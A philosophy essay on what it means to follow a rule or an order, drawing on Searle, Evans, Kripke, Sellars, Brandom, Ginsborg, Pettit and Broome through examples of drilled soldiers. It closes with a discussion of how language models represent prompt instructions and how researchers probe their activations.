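John Searle agreed with Fodor that when a person follows a rule, the rule's meaning must help cause the behaviour. But he thought that an unconscious rule often adds nothing to an explanation once we have described the mechanism behind the behaviour. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he gives the example of a plant whose leaves turn towards the sun. We could say that the plant follows a rule of facing the light, but the rule becomes unnecessary once botanists discover that a growth hormone called auxin makes the shaded side grow faster. Searle thought that many of the unconscious rules in psychology should be dropped for the same reason. He accepted unconscious mental states, such as the beliefs of a man who is asleep, only if their owner could in principle become conscious of them, and nobody could become conscious of the rules that Chomsky proposed.

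In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle describes a beginner skier whose instructor tells him to lean forward, bend his ankles and keep his weight on the downhill ski. The beginner tries to do what he was told, and the instructions guide him. After some years he skis well and no longer thinks about them. Searle says that the rules have become irrelevant, because practice has given the skier bodily abilities that let him ski without them. Many psychologists would say instead that the rules have become unconscious and now work faster.

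Allen (2019), in *The Tacit Dimensions of Normative Rules*, replies that Searle ignores how people come to act in such regular ways, which is by tacitly recognising regularities. That may be true of much learning, but it doesn't settle whether a rule is still at work in the skier today, because a rule can help someone learn a skill without playing a part in how they later perform it.

Searle's objection works well against rules that could only ever have been wired in. The plant contains nothing that anyone could replace to make it follow a different rule, and saying that it reads a rule adds nothing to saying that it grows faster on one side. The objection is weaker against orders, which, like a computer's programs, change while the mechanism stays the same. Engineers can explain everything a computer does in terms of voltages, but if they left out the stored program, they couldn't explain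 why the same wiring produced different behaviour a minute later. The expert skier is a more doubtful case. To find out whether he still has the old rule in some form, we would want to know what happens when he has to change it.

### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans invented a tiny language that shows how such a test could work. It has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). A sentence is a name followed by a predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* refers to John and *F* means "is bald", then *aF* means that John is bald.

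One theory of the language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) sets out another, which has 21 clauses. Ten clauses state what the names refer to, ten state what the predicates are true of, and the last states that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to. The two theories assign the same meaning to each sentence, so they are related in the same way as the two grammars in the Danish schools.

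Two imaginary speakers, Lister and Parser, both understand all 100 sentences of a language perfectly. Lister has learned each sentence separately, as tourists learn phrases from a phrase book, while Parser has learned the words. No conversation in the language, however long, would show which speaker was which. Gareth Evans held that they still differ, because their understanding has different causes. Lister has 100 separate inner states, one for each sentence. Parser has 20, one for each word, and two of them combine whenever he understands a sentence. Each state helps to explain how he responds to ten different sentences.

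The difference shows when the speakers learn, forget or change something.

| | Lister | Parser |
|---|---|---|
| Inner states behind the 100 sentences | 100 | 20 |
| Sentences he understands after lessons on ten well-chosen ones | 10 | 100 |
| Sentences he loses if one state fails | 1 | 10 |
| Sentences that change if he revises one state | 1 | 10 |

The ten well-chosen sentences would be *aF*, *bG*, *cH* and so on, with each word appearing once. If Parser can tell which word is the name and what it contributes, he can then understand the other 90 sentences without having heard them, whereas Lister has to learn those one at a time.

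Illness or injury would provide more evidence. If Parser loses his state for *a*, he will stop understanding all ten sentences that begin with *a* but still understand the other 90. If he loses the states for both *a* and *F*, he will lose 19 sentences, since *aF* contains both words. Lister might also lose ten sentences, but they probably wouldn't all share a word. If ten of his states failed at random, the chance that he would lose exactly the ten sentences containing some particular word is about one in 870 billion.

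Finally, suppose both speakers find out that *a* refers to John's brother, not John. Parser corrects one state, which changes his understanding of ten sentences. Lister hears that *aF* is about the brother and corrects his understanding of that sentence, but he still takes *aG* to be about John.

This is the kind of evidence Quine asked for. It concerns what people do in observable circumstances, and it could distinguish between two sets of rules that fit everything they say. It could in principle also be used on the Danish boys, since a boy who forgot one rule of the Latin-style grammar would start making mistakes in a different group of sentences from a boy who forgot one rule of the modern grammar.

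### Davies's common cause

Neither speaker needs anything like a sentence in his head stating what *a* refers to. Parser has what philosophers call tacit knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that they introduced the term for knowledge that people can rarely put into words and that is largely or wholly inaccessible to consciousness. Martin Davies made the idea more exact. A speaker has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the responses that fit the pattern it describes also have a common cause, so that the same inner state is at work whenever he hears a sentence with *a* in it.

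Davies also saw that evidence from forgetting could mislead us. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a speaker he invented to show this, who works from the list, like Lister, and stores the results in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. We can imagine that one kind flows along the rows, each of which holds the sentences for one name, and the other flows down the columns, each of which holds the sentences for one predicate. If the supply to a row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences with that name, just as Parser would. But the ten cells fail together because they share a nutrient supply, which has nothing to do with what they store. Revision is a better test than loss, because if the speaker learns that *aF* is about John's brother, the shared supply will not update the other nine cells.

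The essay doubts that revision fully solves the problem, because someone might invent an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision. It is hard to see how that story would go. We could add a device that alters the rest of a row whenever the speaker corrects one cell. But the cells store different things, about being bald, being happy and so on, and the device would have to change which person each cell is about while leaving the rest of its content alone. To always do this correctly, it would have to keep track of what the name contributes to each sentence. It would then be a single state that governs how the speaker interprets the name, which is what Davies wanted.

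How speakers revise their use of a language can reveal even very small differences in their internal states. Wright noticed that Gareth Evans gave Parser 20 states although the theory has 21 clauses, leaving out the clause about how names and predicates combine. We could build the content of this clause into each of the ten predicates, which would give a theory with 20 clauses. Hence the subtitle of Davies's 1987 paper, "can a 5% difference matter?". Suppose that the community starts using its sentences to talk about yesterday, so that *aF* now means that John was bald yesterday. A speaker with a separate state for combining words can make one correction that covers all 100 sentences, while a speaker who has the principle built into each predicate will have to make ten corrections and may forget some of them.

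More seriously, Wright asks why we should use a theory about reference and truth to describe what causes what inside a speaker. We could instead keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This is a good objection to the claim that the causal facts oblige us to adopt one theory of meaning. It is a weaker objection to the claim that Parser tacitly represents what *a* refers to, since Wright's amended list also includes the common cause. It is still disputed whether that cause stands for anything. If Parser changes the state in the right way when he learns something new about whom the name belongs to, that is at least some evidence that the state stands for something.

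### Rats and poison

Gareth Evans denied that Parser's 20 states are beliefs. A rat that has been ill after eating a food will avoid it, and we may say casually that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But avoiding the food is the only thing the rat can do with this "belief". As Wright explains, a person who believes that something is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from his family, feed it to them, or take a little every day to build up resistance. What he does depends on what else he believes and wants. Parser's grasp of what *a* contributes is like the rat's aversion, because he uses it only to understand and produce sentences with *a* in them.

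*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge isn't a form of knowledge, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. That may be right about the word "knowledge", but a state can cause behaviour even if its owner couldn't cite it as a reason.

The rat example also shows how much an order differs from a rule of grammar. Cole can use what the sergeant said to decide what to do, but he can also pass it on to a deaf comrade, complain about it in the canteen, or work out from it that an inspection is coming. The impressionist in the squad uses the same information to predict Cole's movements. A soldier can therefore use an order he has understood for many purposes, so it passes the test that tacit knowledge of grammar fails. Cole thus represents his orders in much the same way as he believes that the guardroom has a door.

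Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's idea to language models. Davies thought that artificial neural networks would not meet his requirements, but Budding argues that current models can, and that some probably do. One of her examples is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered a model internally so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. Its description of the walk to the tower then included the Brandenburg Gate. One change affected many different outputs in an appropriate way, as happens when Parser revises a word. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and the experiment altered a fact about a building, not an instruction.

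### The queen that comes out early

People sometimes naturally talk as if a behaviour had a single inner cause when it has none. In his review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett describes a chess program designer who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because the designer could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But no line in the rival program meant anything like "get the queen out early". The habit emerged from many other things the program did.

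We can imagine three chess programs that all bring the queen out early. The first has a line of code specifically for this. The second has no such line, but its evaluation of a position includes a bonus for every square its queen attacks, and this bonus causes all the early queen moves. The third, which is like Dennett's, looks only a few moves ahead, favours moves that make threats, and does not avoid losing time. Its early queen moves result from the combination of these tendencies. A programmer could stop the early queen moves in the first program by deleting the line and in the second by reducing the bonus. The third has no particular part to change. Making it look further ahead would keep its queen at home more often, but would also change the rest of its play.

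The first program represents the rule explicitly. The second represents it tacitly at most. Its early queen moves have a common cause, but one might say that the bonus represents the value of an active queen rather than the rule. The third conforms to the rule without representing it. We can use the rule to beat this program, but the rule doesn't explain its moves any more than a rule about mowing explains when Oscar changes his password.

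Fodor took cases of this sort into account in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where his view is more modest than his remark about Kepler. He distinguishes between a machine's program and the data it operates on. The data must be explicit, but the rules in the program need not be, because engineers can build them into the machine. A chess program can do without a stored sentence about queens, but it must store where the queen is to work out where to move it.

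In the parade ground example, the order to fix bayonets is like the position of the queen, and the rule that privates do what their sergeant orders is like the program. Fodor's distinction therefore separates the same two things as the regress argument did: the order, which Cole has to store, and the rule, which may just be how he responds to orders.

### Four grades

An instruction can be present in a system to different degrees:

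- It is explicit if some inner item encodes it and the system reads or operates on that item, as a computer does with a stored line of code.
- It is tacit if nothing encodes it but one inner state causes all the behaviour that the instruction covers, like Parser's state for a name.
- It is merely readable if inner states vary with the instruction, so that an observer could work out what it was, but the system makes no use of them.
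- It is absent if nothing inside the system corresponds to it, even though the behaviour may fit, as with Dennett's chess program.

An instruction can be detectable in a system's internal state without helping the system follow it. Suppose a sergeant always shouts "Present arms" louder than any other order, so that every recruit's pulse jumps when he hears it. A doctor with a heart monitor could tell when the sergeant gave that order. But the pulse has no effect on what the recruits do with their rifles, and a drug that kept it steady would not change the drill. Similarly, a probe (a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activity) may detect an instruction that the model isn't using.

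Budding distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge partly by how much interpretation an observer needs to find it. That is sensible for engineers, but it means an instruction could become explicit because someone built a better instrument. Whether Cole is following an order can't depend on the state of neuroscience, so it seems better to define the grades by what the system itself does with its inner states.

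Dependence on an order already rules out the last two grades. If Baker does one thing on hearing "Slope arms" and another on hearing "About turn", then something in him must differ between the two occasions, and the difference must affect how he moves. To respond differently to all twenty orders, a recruit needs at least twenty distinguishable inner states. That takes the equivalent of at least five on-off switches, since four have only sixteen settings. This conclusion is secure but modest, because a voice-operated light switch also has inner states that vary with what its owner says and that affect the light.

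Dependence alone doesn't show that the orders share any causes. Someone could respond correctly to all twenty through twenty separate connections, like Lister or Block's lookup table. But the twenty orders are built from eight parts, the five commands and the three delays, and Cole carried out the fifteen new orders without having practised them. We would expect this if he had a state for each part, but it would be surprising if he had a separate state for each order. If a blow to the head made him forget what "at the second whistle" meant, he would presumably lose all five orders that contain it and keep the other fifteen.

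It is a separate question whether he represents the general rule of obedience, even tacitly, and revision is again the best test. Suppose an officer tells the squad that the sergeant is under arrest and that they should take their orders from the corporal instead. If Cole immediately starts to ignore all twenty of the sergeant's orders and carry out the corporal's, his obedience to each of the sergeant's orders probably had a common cause. Baker might keep responding to the sergeant's voice until somebody trained him to stop, one command at a time.

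Dunn speaks no English and copies Cole. His movements depend on all twenty orders, so he must have inner states that vary with the orders and affect what he does. A scientist who could read these states could tell which order the sergeant had given. Yet the states seem to represent Cole's movements, not the sergeant's orders. This shows only when Cole makes a mistake, because Dunn's inner state then matches what Cole did and not what the sergeant said.

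## Error and correctness in following a rule

A soldier who mishears an order may make the wrong movement while sincerely trying to obey. His belief that he is following the order doesn't make the movement correct. Wittgenstein writes in section 202 of *Philosophical Investigations* that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule". If thinking so were enough, nobody could get a rule wrong, and rules would require nothing of anyone. Some philosophers conclude that following an instruction depends most on a standard by which one's act can be mistaken, and that neither the right output nor an inner record can supply this standard.

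Wittgenstein also says in section 202 that obeying a rule is a practice. A few sections earlier, he gives the example of a signpost, which guides a walker only because people regularly use signposts in a certain way and have trained the walker to do the same. He counts giving orders among such customs, and denies that someone could have given or understood an order only once in history. On this view, if a man had shouted "Fix bayonets" once, in a world without armies or orders, his hearers could not have obeyed correctly or incorrectly.

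But a standard can apply to someone who isn't following it. The order to fix bayonets applies to the private who didn't hear it and to the one who refuses. Both do the wrong thing by the sergeant's standard, and neither is following his order. So we also need to know what role the standard plays in what a person does. Two cases are useful tests. Baker has mastered five drill commands but ignores any delay added to them. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, describes a parrot that pecks at something green when its trainer says "green". Baker and the parrot both reliably do the right thing, but it is unclear whether either does it as the right thing to do.

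### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) asks what could make one answer correct and another mistaken. His example is about arithmetic, but it is easy to turn into an order. Suppose the sergeant has told Grant, the storeman, to add up the rounds whenever two crates arrive. No crate has ever held as many as 57. Today one holds 68 and the other 57, and Grant writes down 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have written 5, because by "add" he has always meant a different operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

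x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

| Rounds in the two crates | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything Grant has written so far fits both columns. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he allows Grant a perfect memory of everything he has done, said and thought. He asks which fact about Grant makes it true that he meant plus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, this fact must also justify Grant's confidence that he ought to write 125 now. Kripke admits that the sceptic's suggestion is wild, but if it is false, something must make it false.

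Grant might appeal to an instruction in his head. He learned to add by counting marbles into one heap, counting more into another, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" Grant meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic could reinterpret an instruction about how to count in the same way, which leads back to the regress of interpretations. So although Grant may have an inner formula that causes him to write 125, adding a formula to his head won't settle which answers are correct unless something already settles what the formula requires.

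### Mistakes and dispositions

Another natural answer is that Grant was disposed all along to write 125 if two such crates arrived. On this view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give sums, and to mean quus is to be disposed to give the results in the last column.

Boghossian's objections to dispositions, which concern mistakes and very long sentences, go back to Kripke. Some numbers are too long for Grant to add in his lifetime, so his dispositions also fit a rule that gives the sum for numbers he could manage and 5 for all others. Or suppose Grant always answers one too low when the first number is 6, so that he gives 10 for 6 and 5, and 11 for 6 and 6. If his dispositions settle what he means, he is correctly following an unusual rule and has made no mistakes. Kripke also objects that we can learn from a disposition only what Grant will write, whereas the sceptic asked what he should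 write.

Defenders of dispositions point out that salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve if the water is already saturated. Grant may likewise be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, even if he would tire or die before working out some of them. But it is hard to say what he would do with enough time and brainpower. Kripke remarks that a person whose brain was stuffed with extra matter might go mad, or start to behave according to a quus-like rule. We could stipulate that the bigger brain would let Grant carry out his intention to add, but the sceptic is asking whether he has that intention.

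In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland (2024) describes a more careful dispositional account by the philosopher Jared Warren. Warren builds complex dispositions out of simple ones, much as someone who can add single digits and carry can add long numbers. He counts only dispositions that appear in the great majority of normal situations and give the same result on rechecking, which deals with occasional slips. Critics reply that Warren has no good reason to count only the dispositions that we already regard as free of mistakes. If Grant regularly forgets to carry at the end of a long shift, and forgets again when he checks, we call his tiredness abnormal because we already think he means to add.

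The objection that dispositions don't establish what Grant should write seems weaker. Ginsborg takes it seriously, since nobody says that a grain of salt dissolves as it ought to. But she observes that one can have good reason to use a word incorrectly. If the enemy captured Grant and asked how many rounds he had, he might have good reason to say 5, though that answer would still be incorrect. So correctness here doesn't mean having a reason to give the answer. If something about Grant did determine that he meant plus, it would follow that 125 was correct. (For judgments in general, Papineau (1999) argues that there are truths about how we ought to judge, and that they cause no special difficulty for someone who thinks that nature is all there is.) The main difficulty is therefore explaining mistakes.

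Dispositions may also be better suited to explaining what gives a mental state its content. Reiland distinguishes this from what it is for a person to be guided by the meaning of a word. Guidance requires something that makes Grant's answer reasonable from his own point of view, but content does not. David Lewis suggests that we should interpret people as having in mind the most natural properties that fit the evidence, which would favour plus over quus. This may therefore be a good theory of content even though Grant has never thought about naturalness. Tyler Burge's suggestion that evolution has given us some basic abilities to represent things may be a good theory of content too. Such theories could help explain why Cole's inner state stands for fixing bayonets, without yet explaining why using it counts as following an order.

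If reliable dispositions were also enough for following an instruction, Cole, Baker and the parrot would each count as following the commands he responds to. Anyone who wants to exclude the parrot has to add another condition.

One could say that meaning plus is a basic fact that doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke thought this view might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because a finite mind would somehow have to contain the right answer to endlessly many sums. Ginsborg adds that this view doesn't explain why someone who means plus usually goes on to give sums.

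### Agreeing with the regiment

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for such a fact. People can properly say that Grant means plus if his answers agree with theirs often enough. They will then accept his totals and trust him with the stores. If he starts writing 5, they will stop saying that he can add. This explains the practice of calling answers mistakes, because other people can reject an answer that Grant accepts.

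But the regiment may be wrong too. Suppose every soldier has learned the same faulty method of carrying digits in addition. They all agree on a total, and an outside auditor points out that it is a hundred rounds short. If "correct" means what the regiment would accept, the auditor must be mistaken. Wright (1984) agrees that a whole community is ultimately no better able than one person to supply a standard that holds independently of what anyone accepts. We could bring in a larger community that includes the auditor, but it could also be wrong.

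Kripke's solution easily counts Cole as a rule-follower, since he does what his comrades would do. It also seems to count Baker as one, at least when the sergeant sticks to the five commands. The parrot pecks where we would point, so agreement alone doesn't explain why we hesitate to say that it follows an instruction. Pettit makes a related complaint about people in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*. He says that on Kripke's reading, calling someone a rule-follower is only an honorific that marks him as a proper member of the community, and doesn't imply that he is trying to get anything right.

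### Sellars's bees

Wilfrid Sellars thought that philosophers had overlooked a possibility between obeying a rule with the rule in mind and merely happening to conform to it. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he considers a bee that returns from a clover field and performs a dance of turns and wiggles. It seems right to say that each wiggle occurs because it is part of the dance, but this doesn't imply that the bee has the dance in mind or intends to perform it. Groups of bees that danced this way were more likely to survive, so the pattern as a whole helps explain why a bee today makes a particular wiggle. Sellars called behaviour of this kind pattern-governed. The drift of the badly aligned car isn't pattern-governed, because the rule of keeping left plays no part in explaining why its wheel is crooked.

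Training can shape behaviour in people as evolution does in bees. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage that defines pattern-governed behaviour as behaviour that shows a pattern because someone or something has reinforced the tendency to produce it and weakened the tendency to depart from it. Baker's drill fits this definition, because the sergeant praised him when he fixed his bayonet at the right words and shouted at him when he didn't. His movements now occur because they fit the drill, so he isn't conforming by accident, but he needn't have the rule in mind or intend to follow it.

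It also fits the parrot, since Sellars can say that the parrot differs from a speaker because its response is isolated. A child who has learned the word "green" goes on to learn that green things are coloured and that nothing green all over is red, and she can correct a playmate. Sellars also distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. The rule that chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour guides the clockmaker, not the clock. In the same way, the rule that recruits ought to respond promptly may guide the sergeant who trains Baker without guiding Baker. Cole can train and correct recruits himself, so he can use the rule as the sergeant does.

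This is a helpful way to describe Baker, but it leaves important details open. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars explains meaning by the rule-governed moves people make with words without making clear what those moves are. Kripke's problem also arises again for the bees. If no bee's ancestors ever flew more than ten miles for clover, evolution could not have favoured the dance over another pattern that differs only for clover eleven miles away. For people, Sellars can reply that the trainer knew which pattern he wanted, but the sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the trainer had that pattern in mind.

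### Brandom's two failures

Robert Brandom built on Wittgenstein and Sellars in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He thinks attempts to explain correctness usually fail in one of two ways. "Regulism" treats every standard as an explicit rule, which leads to the regress, because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. "Regularism" treats a standard as just a regularity in what people do, so that a mistake is a departure from the regularity. But if Grant writes 5 today, his answer breaks the regularity of giving sums but fits the regularity of giving quus results. To call it a mistake, we have to decide which regularity counts, and we can't determine that from the acts alone.

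Brandom's alternative starts from standards that are implicit in how people treat one another. He imagines a group in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. Nobody has stated a rule, but by beating intruders the group treats entering without a leaf as wrong. A penalty can also be a change of standing, such as losing the right to attend a festival. In a language, people keep track of what each speaker has committed himself to and what he is entitled to say. For Brandom, the group can punish someone who did nothing wrong, because punishing has its own standards. He doesn't try to reduce all of these standards to facts that involve no standards. His account therefore avoids regularism, but it doesn't explain how there could be standards in the first place.

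An army works much as Brandom describes. When Cole fixes his bayonet too early, the sergeant treats it as a mistake and Cole accepts that it was one. The sergeant also treats Baker's movements as right or wrong, so Baker is subject to the practice. But Baker takes part in it only if he sometimes assesses his own or others' movements, for instance by telling a new recruit that he sloped arms on the wrong command. Brandom compares a parrot that has learned to say "red" with a piece of iron that rusts in damp air. Both respond reliably to their surroundings, but neither treats its response as a reason for anything or as ruling anything out.

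Brandom also takes up Kant's contrast between conforming to laws and acting on a representation of them. He holds that a rational agent's acknowledgement of a rule moves him to act. Stout, in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, objects that this puts the acknowledgement between the rule and the act, so we have two connections to explain instead of one. If acting on an acknowledgement is just being caused to move by it, the reasoning seems to be over before the action begins, and Brandom hasn't said what else acting on it might involve.

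Stout proposes that a rational agent is sensitive to the rules themselves. Iron responds to damp but not to the rule that iron rusts in damp air, so changing the rule in a textbook would make no difference to it. An agent changes what he does when the rules change. Stout says he is subject to a second-order rule to do whatever the rules require, and thinks that respect for the rules is a consequence of this sensitivity, not a separate step that produces the action. If the army reversed the meanings of two commands, Cole would switch as soon as he read the notice, Baker would need weeks of new drill, and the parrot would need to be retrained with seeds. We have already used this test for dependence on a standing rule, but it doesn't explain why Cole regards a lapse as a mistake.

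### Forty-two comes next

Ginsborg thinks we can have a sense of what is appropriate before we grasp any rule. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by listening to other people, much as children learn to count by ones. The child says "42" after "40" without hesitation, and someone asks whether she should have said "43" instead. She may not know what 40 plus 2 is or what all the steps have in common, but she could still be surprised by the question and insist that 42 comes next. Similarly, a child sorting objects by colour may feel that a green spoon belongs in the box with the other green things before she has the concept of green.

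The parrot may sort just as well as the child. Even if its trainer has used only opaque, inedible green things, it will respond to a green apple, because parrots naturally go on that way. Ginsborg thinks that children have natural tendencies too, and that these explain why the child says "42". The child differs from the parrot in having a sense that 42 is appropriate, but this sense doesn't cause her to say it. One of Ginsborg's reasons for believing in this sense is that sorting seems to help children acquire the concept of green. If a child needed the concept before she could sort, sorting couldn't be how she got it. And if she had only the parrot's ability, it is hard to see how sorting would bring her closer to the concept.

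Her main reason, though, is that it seems to offer an answer to Kripke's sceptic. Grant can say that 125 is the appropriate answer given his earlier totals, without first proving what he meant by "add". He means plus because he is disposed to give sums and takes each sum to be appropriate given his earlier totals.

The obvious objection is that Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, finds his answer just as appropriate. Ginsborg, in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, replies that the pupil does go wrong, because he fails to accord with what he did before, and that we can say so without mentioning a rule. She relies on the fact that nobody would hesitate to tell a child that 42 comes after 40, but the pupil doesn't hesitate either. If our natural tendencies produce our sense of what fits, whatever we are inclined to do will seem to fit, including our systematic mistakes. Ginsborg's account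 of what makes someone right is therefore less convincing than her good account of what it is like to take oneself to be right.

Her view easily accommodates Cole and excludes the parrot, but it doesn't treat all drilled recruits alike. Two men with the same drill might respond equally fast, yet only one might think that fixing his bayonet was the right response to the shout. Baker could be either man. His trouble with delays shows that he responds to a narrow range of orders, but not how his own responses seem to him.

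### Crimson flags

Pettit describes following a rule as a kind of control. An air conditioner controls a room's temperature by responding to changes that would push it too high or too low, though it may fail. Someone who follows a rule consciously and intentionally tries to keep his judgments correct, and he knows that he may fail. Doing this all the time would be far too demanding, so Pettit also allows control on standby. A cowboy who lets his cattle follow their noses while he rides behind them singing is still in control if he would notice a stray and bring it back. Similarly, habit may lead us to take a pepper for a tomato, but when we bite into it, the taste raises what Pettit calls a red flag, and we look again.

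Whether a drilled soldier notices his mistakes is a plausible test of his control over the habit. When Baker fixes his bayonet at "one" instead of "three", everyone else is standing still. If this makes him wonder what he missed, he has some control over his habit. If he never notices anything odd, he is like a cowboy who has fallen asleep. Cole moves just as automatically, but he would notice a stray movement.

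A further problem is that when we can't define a rule, it isn't obvious what we are trying to get right. Pettit imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and describes how they might come to do so through practices they have for other reasons. They first become sensitive to a class of things from examples, as even simple animals can. Because they act together, they come to treat the class as something they are all aware of. And because they teach and learn from one another, they come to assume that if two of them classify a thing differently, at least one isn't working properly.

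Suppose the sergeant orders two privates to take the crimson flags out of a pile that also contains scarlet ones. Neither can define crimson, but each has seen examples and has a tendency to go on from them. They disagree about one flag. Because they have a joint task, they take it out of the shade and look again. They would have nothing to argue about if each only wanted to report how the flag looked to him. Their tendencies determine how they go on from the examples, and their habit of treating disagreement as a sign of error lets them regard some of their own responses as mistakes. The parrot is sensitive to colour but, as far as we know, lacks this habit. Like the regiment that can't carry, though, the two men might agree in good light and still be wrong, and Kripke's sceptic will ask what they would be wrong about.

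### Doing the sum again

Broome (2016), in *Responses*, tries to account for mistakes within a single person. He distinguishes two pupils who say that 1000 plus 2 is 1004. One thinks addition stops at 1000 and is picking a number at random. The other thinks the question has a right answer and that he has found it. In Broome's phrase, the answer "seems right" to the second pupil, meaning that he recognises that there are wrong answers, that his might be one of them, and that checking would make sense. Broome doesn't mean that the pupil has a special feeling. The pupil therefore implicitly endorses his answer, even if he says nothing to himself about it.

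If someone follows a rule as he understands it, it may appear that whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein says that in such a case we can't talk about "right" at all. Broome answers that what seems right to him on one occasion may differ from what would usually seem right. Suppose Grant adds a long column of figures and gets 1,836, then does it again several times and mostly gets 1,846. The second total shows what Broome calls his steady disposition, which determines what is correct by Grant's own rule, so his first total was wrong even though it seemed right.

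Broome reports a criticism from Pettit, who asks what an answer seems like when it seems right. It can't seem to Grant that he would get the same total on most attempts, since he isn't thinking about that. Broome agrees, and replies that it seems to Grant that his total conforms to addition, though conforming to his rule consists in the steady disposition. This is a fair reply, but it means that Grant could be wrong about his own standard. If he always forgot to carry, he would get the sum wrong even when he followed his own rule correctly. Broome accepts this, because he wants to explain reasoning, and someone who follows a faulty rule is still reasoning. His answer is less satisfactory for orders, because the sergeant told Grant to add, and Grant's steady disposition doesn't change what the sergeant asked for. We can still say that Grant is following the order badly, since he is trying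 to do what the sergeant asked.

Broome would count Cole as following a rule, since it makes sense to Cole to check whether he did the right thing. Baker would count too if he ever regarded a response as a possible mistake. The parrot has a steady disposition, but presumably nothing seems right to it in Broome's sense. Broome (2012) points out in *Comments on Boghossian* that our disposition to answer 125 usually works through calculation, which is something we do. Calculation also distinguishes Grant from the parrot, but it can't fully explain rule-following, because calculating already involves following rules.

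### Noticing one's own mistake

Readiness to correct oneself is the most useful sign of rule-following that these accounts offer, and it might seem to require a representation of the rule. Suppose the sergeant shouts "Fix bayonets when I reach three", and Cole fixes his at "two", then realises his mistake and takes the bayonet off before anyone speaks. Unless he noticed the mistake by watching the men beside him, he must have kept some record of the number and compared it with what he did. This is a good reason to think he represents the order.

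Correcting oneself under a general rule needn't work this way. Ginsborg's child might say "43", stop, and change it to "42" because 43 sounded wrong. The privates compare one man's judgment of the flag with the other's, and Grant compares his first total with his second. None of them compares an answer with a stored statement of the rule. Ginsborg allows that a tacit representation of adding two might help produce the child's answers, but denies that the child could base her sense of what fits on something she can't access. So self-correction alone doesn't show whether such a representation exists.

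It may still require a less detailed kind of representation. Grant could not regard his two totals as competing answers unless he took them to be answers to the same question. Broome says that someone who intends to follow a rule only has to pick it out somehow, perhaps by a name such as "addition", and need not know in advance what it requires in each case. People often represent orders this way too. If Cole has forgotten whether the sergeant said three or four, he still knows that there was an order and that he could get it wrong, and he can ask the man next to him.

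## How language models process instructions in a prompt

A language model told to "Answer in German" is in roughly the position of Ryle's soldier. We can test whether its behaviour depends on the order by giving it a different one. With simple orders, it clearly does. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of opposing instructions, such as answering in JSON (a strict data format) or in plain English. When a prompt contained only one of the two, every model complied at least 94% of the time. A model that always answered the same way would have complied about half the time, because it could satisfy only one instruction in each pair.

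As with the recruits, this dependence rules out the two lowest grades of representation, but it doesn't show which inner states are responsible or whether they stand for anything.

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each of its layers updates these lists in turn. A layer can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not the other way, so the activations at a full stop can reflect the whole sentence before it but nothing after it. At the end of the prompt, the model uses the last layer's activations to score every token that could come next. It adds one of the high-scoring tokens to the text and repeats the process.

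The prompt stays in place while the model writes, so the model could in principle go back to the words of the instruction for each new token and never form a summary of them. It would be like a soldier who carries his orders on a card, whereas Cole needed an inner record of Monday's order because the sound of it was gone by Thursday.

### Probes

Researchers look for such a summary in two main ways. One is to train a probe on the model's activations. For example, they might train it to predict whether a prompt asked for an animal's colour or asked whether the animal can fly.

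1. We write several hundred prompts, half with each instruction, and run the model on them.
2. We record the activations at one token in one layer, such as the full stop that ends the instruction.
3. We train the probe on most of these records. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It guesses "colour" if the total is above a threshold and "flight" if it is below. Training looks for the weights that produce the fewest mistakes.
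4. We test the probe on the records we left out.

If the probe gets nearly all of these right, the activations contain the information. But the weights are part of the probe, not the model, and the model need not combine its activations in that way. The probe may be detecting information that the model doesn't use to follow the instruction, much as the doctor could tell from a heart monitor when the sergeant had shouted "Present arms".

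Traces of an instruction are also easy to find in a model's internal representations, because the instruction is part of the text that the model processes. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received the same questions with and without a sentence telling them to reason step by step. Adding the sentence gave the same question a distinct internal representation. This would be unsurprising even in a model that ignored the sentence, since fifteen extra tokens on any topic might leave a trace.

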